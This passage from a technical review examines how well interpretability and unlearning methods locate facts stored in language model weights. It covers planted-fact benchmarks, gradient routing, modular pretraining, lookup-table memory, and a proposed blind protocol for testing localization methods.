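Yet more than half of the roughly 300 neurons that Hard Concrete selected in the first column were outside the planted set. Only one neuron in a thousand belongs to that set, so even though selection multiplies a neuron's odds of belonging by about 900, the odds are still slightly worse than even. Letting the method select five times as many neurons raised its recall to 68%, but only about 14% of those selections were right.

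Specificity was worse in a larger model. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons Hard Concrete picked lowered the score on the target passage by 57.7 points and on the other memorized passages by 14.7 points on average. In GPT-2 XL, erasing one mailing address damaged other addresses, with similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method picks the wrong neurons or the model uses the same ones for related passages. The first benchmark cannot settle this, because it planted each sentence in a separate model. It also never tested a method on a model with no planted sentence, and a method that must always pick a set number of neurons could not have returned an empty result.

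### Planting among ordinary text

Boglioni and colleagues object that this kind of planting trains only the selected weights, without balancing the new sentence against general language modelling. In their own models, which had one and seven billion weights, they mixed passages about 1,200 invented people into ordinary text. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% drawn from most of the network's weights. Passages about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

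They used the AUC to measure how well unlearning methods located these weights. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from the right set scores higher than a random weight from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three leading methods reached 0.515. A method given the right weights reached 0.915.

These scores measure where unlearning methods make their changes, so they are weak evidence about methods built only to locate facts. The planted weights were also unnaturally placed, scattered through almost the whole network, whereas AlphaEdit, one of the three methods, edits early-to-middle MLP layers. However, counting only the components that a method could edit did not improve the scores. Targeting the right weights also did not always make removal more durable. For numerical details, the best of the leading methods resisted recovery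 attacks as well as the method that was given the location.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for localization in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's original weights or in LoRA, a small set of added low-rank matrices. Their locator had an AUC of 0.98 and chose correctly in 17 of 18 blind pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. But when they tried to remove 36 facts, changing the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of them, and the weights that held the fact were the better place to intervene in only 17. So a method can identify the storage site even when success at removal reveals almost nothing about it. Choosing between two large sets of weights is far easier than finding one rank-one part.

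### Training that confines knowledge

The restricted updates in these invented-people models come from *gradient routing*, a technique that Cloud and others introduced in 2024. It controls which weights each training example can change. Experimenters can use it from the start of pretraining, which gives them a known location for the planted facts without a separate round of fine-tuning.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the technique and measured how much knowledge ends up outside the weights reserved for it. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved weights and the token vectors at the input. For some of the English text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the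 model learned to work without them. They trained normally on the remaining text, which was unlabelled and in some runs included part of the Spanish.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero and tested the model's Spanish. They measured *leakage* by how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in training to do equally well. In one run, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish left as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. In their largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights too, apparently because those weights had already specialized in Spanish, an effect researchers call *absorption*.

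Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a related design to five billion weights. They added a small MLP module to each layer for each special field, such as virology or nuclear physics. Removing a field's modules left the model about as weak in that field as a model that had never trained on texts from it. When only half of the training data had labels, an 800-million-weight model with its modules removed did as well on the removed fields as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled texts instead produced a model that did as well on those fields as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training.

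The 60% doesn't measure leakage alone, because general text also helps a model predict virology papers. But the design does let some knowledge leak, because in the experiments on real data, text from a specialized field also updated the shared weights half the time. A clean control would require turning those updates off.

These projects confine a whole language or field, which is much coarser than a single fact. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ghosal and others that isolates many individual facts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to relocate knowledge that a model already has. It trains new expert modules on the target texts and trains the old ones on general text with the new modules switched off, so that the old copy decays. If that works for single facts, experimenters could move a fact about a real landmark to a known place in the weights.

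### Lookup tables with known addresses

Some architectures include an explicit table from which the model retrieves a few rows for each token. In a memory layer, the model chooses rows by comparing its input with learned keys, so training can change which rows a name retrieves. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use fixed addresses instead. Their module, Engram, which they built into a model with 27 billion weights, works in three steps:

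1. A fixed formula converts the last few tokens into several row numbers.
2. The module joins those rows into one vector.
3. A gate compares the vector with the residual stream and decides how much of it to add.

Anyone can therefore calculate which rows "Space Needle" retrieves before running the model, but the calculation doesn't show what those rows store. The other layers train on the same text and may learn the city themselves. Different phrases can also share a row, although Cheng and colleagues use several formulas per phrase to limit interference. They say the table mainly replaces the work early layers would otherwise do to piece together familiar names. Adding it raised scores more on a test of general reasoning (5.0 points) than on one of knowledge (3.4 points). The rows for "Space Needle" may thus hold the tower's identity, with the city stored elsewhere.

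Experimenters could create a proper control by freezing every weight except the rows for an invented tower's name and training those rows until the model gives the tower's city. The rows for a second invented name, which shares no addresses with the first, would serve as the empty site.

### Does success carry over to natural facts?

Chang and colleagues' five methods ranked in much the same order on planted sentences and on naturally memorized passages, which is some evidence that planted tests are informative. Both benchmarks test recall of exact wording, though, and a model can recite a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) adds that memory for a whole paragraph, unlike knowledge of a single fact, depends on many triggers in the text.

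A natural fact is probably harder to find than a planted one, because it may have several copies and share its weights with many other facts. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark for locating errors in medical text, treats finding planted errors as a necessary condition, because a method that misses a clean, isolated case can't be expected to find messier ones. For the same reason, failure on planted facts should count heavily against a method, while success only qualifies it for harder tests.

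A method can also succeed spuriously if planting a fact leaves a recognizable trace. Holmov and colleagues found that a mask trained on edits to a single layer also removed the abnormal attention caused by edits spread over several layers. A method could learn to detect such side effects without locating the fact, so ROME is a poor way to plant one. Boglioni and colleagues checked their own models for such a trace by training a classifier to recognize the restricted weights. The classifier scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

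Experimenters can make planted facts more natural by planting two copies, or by choosing weights that already serve similar landmarks. Such overlap needs its own test, because *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats where knowledge is stored and how much structure it shares with other knowledge as separate questions. With gradient routing, experimenters can also add realism by labelling only some of the passages about a tower. Absorption should then draw much of what the model learns from the unlabelled passages into the same weights.

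### A blind protocol

In the following protocol, two teams test whether a method can judge a proposed site, such as the rank-one part of layer 12.

1. *Plant the facts.* The first team invents 80 towers and gives each a real city at random. For each tower, it trains a rank-one addition to one MLP layer's second matrix on varied passages that name the city, with all other weights frozen.
2. *Make matched empty sites.* In a different layer, it trains an equally large addition on passages about the same tower that leave out the city. A method that merely detects changed weights, or weights that respond to the tower's name, will be fooled by these.
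3. *Check the planting.* It merges all the additions into the model. Subtracting a planted part should reduce the tower's score to the no-knowledge level, and subtracting an empty one should leave the city intact.
4. *Fix the budget.* Both teams agree on the test wordings, the number of model runs per site and the result that will count as "holds the city".
5. *Judge blind.* The second team receives the finished model, without earlier checkpoints, and one candidate site per tower. Half of the candidates are planted and half are empty, in random order. It submits all its verdicts before the first team reveals the answers.

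Suppose the second team accepts 32 of the 40 planted sites and 4 of the 40 empty ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.1, or 8, but with so few false alarms the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 30. The estimate also applies only to rivals like the empty sites, so later rounds should include relays for cities planted in earlier layers, and towers with two planted copies.
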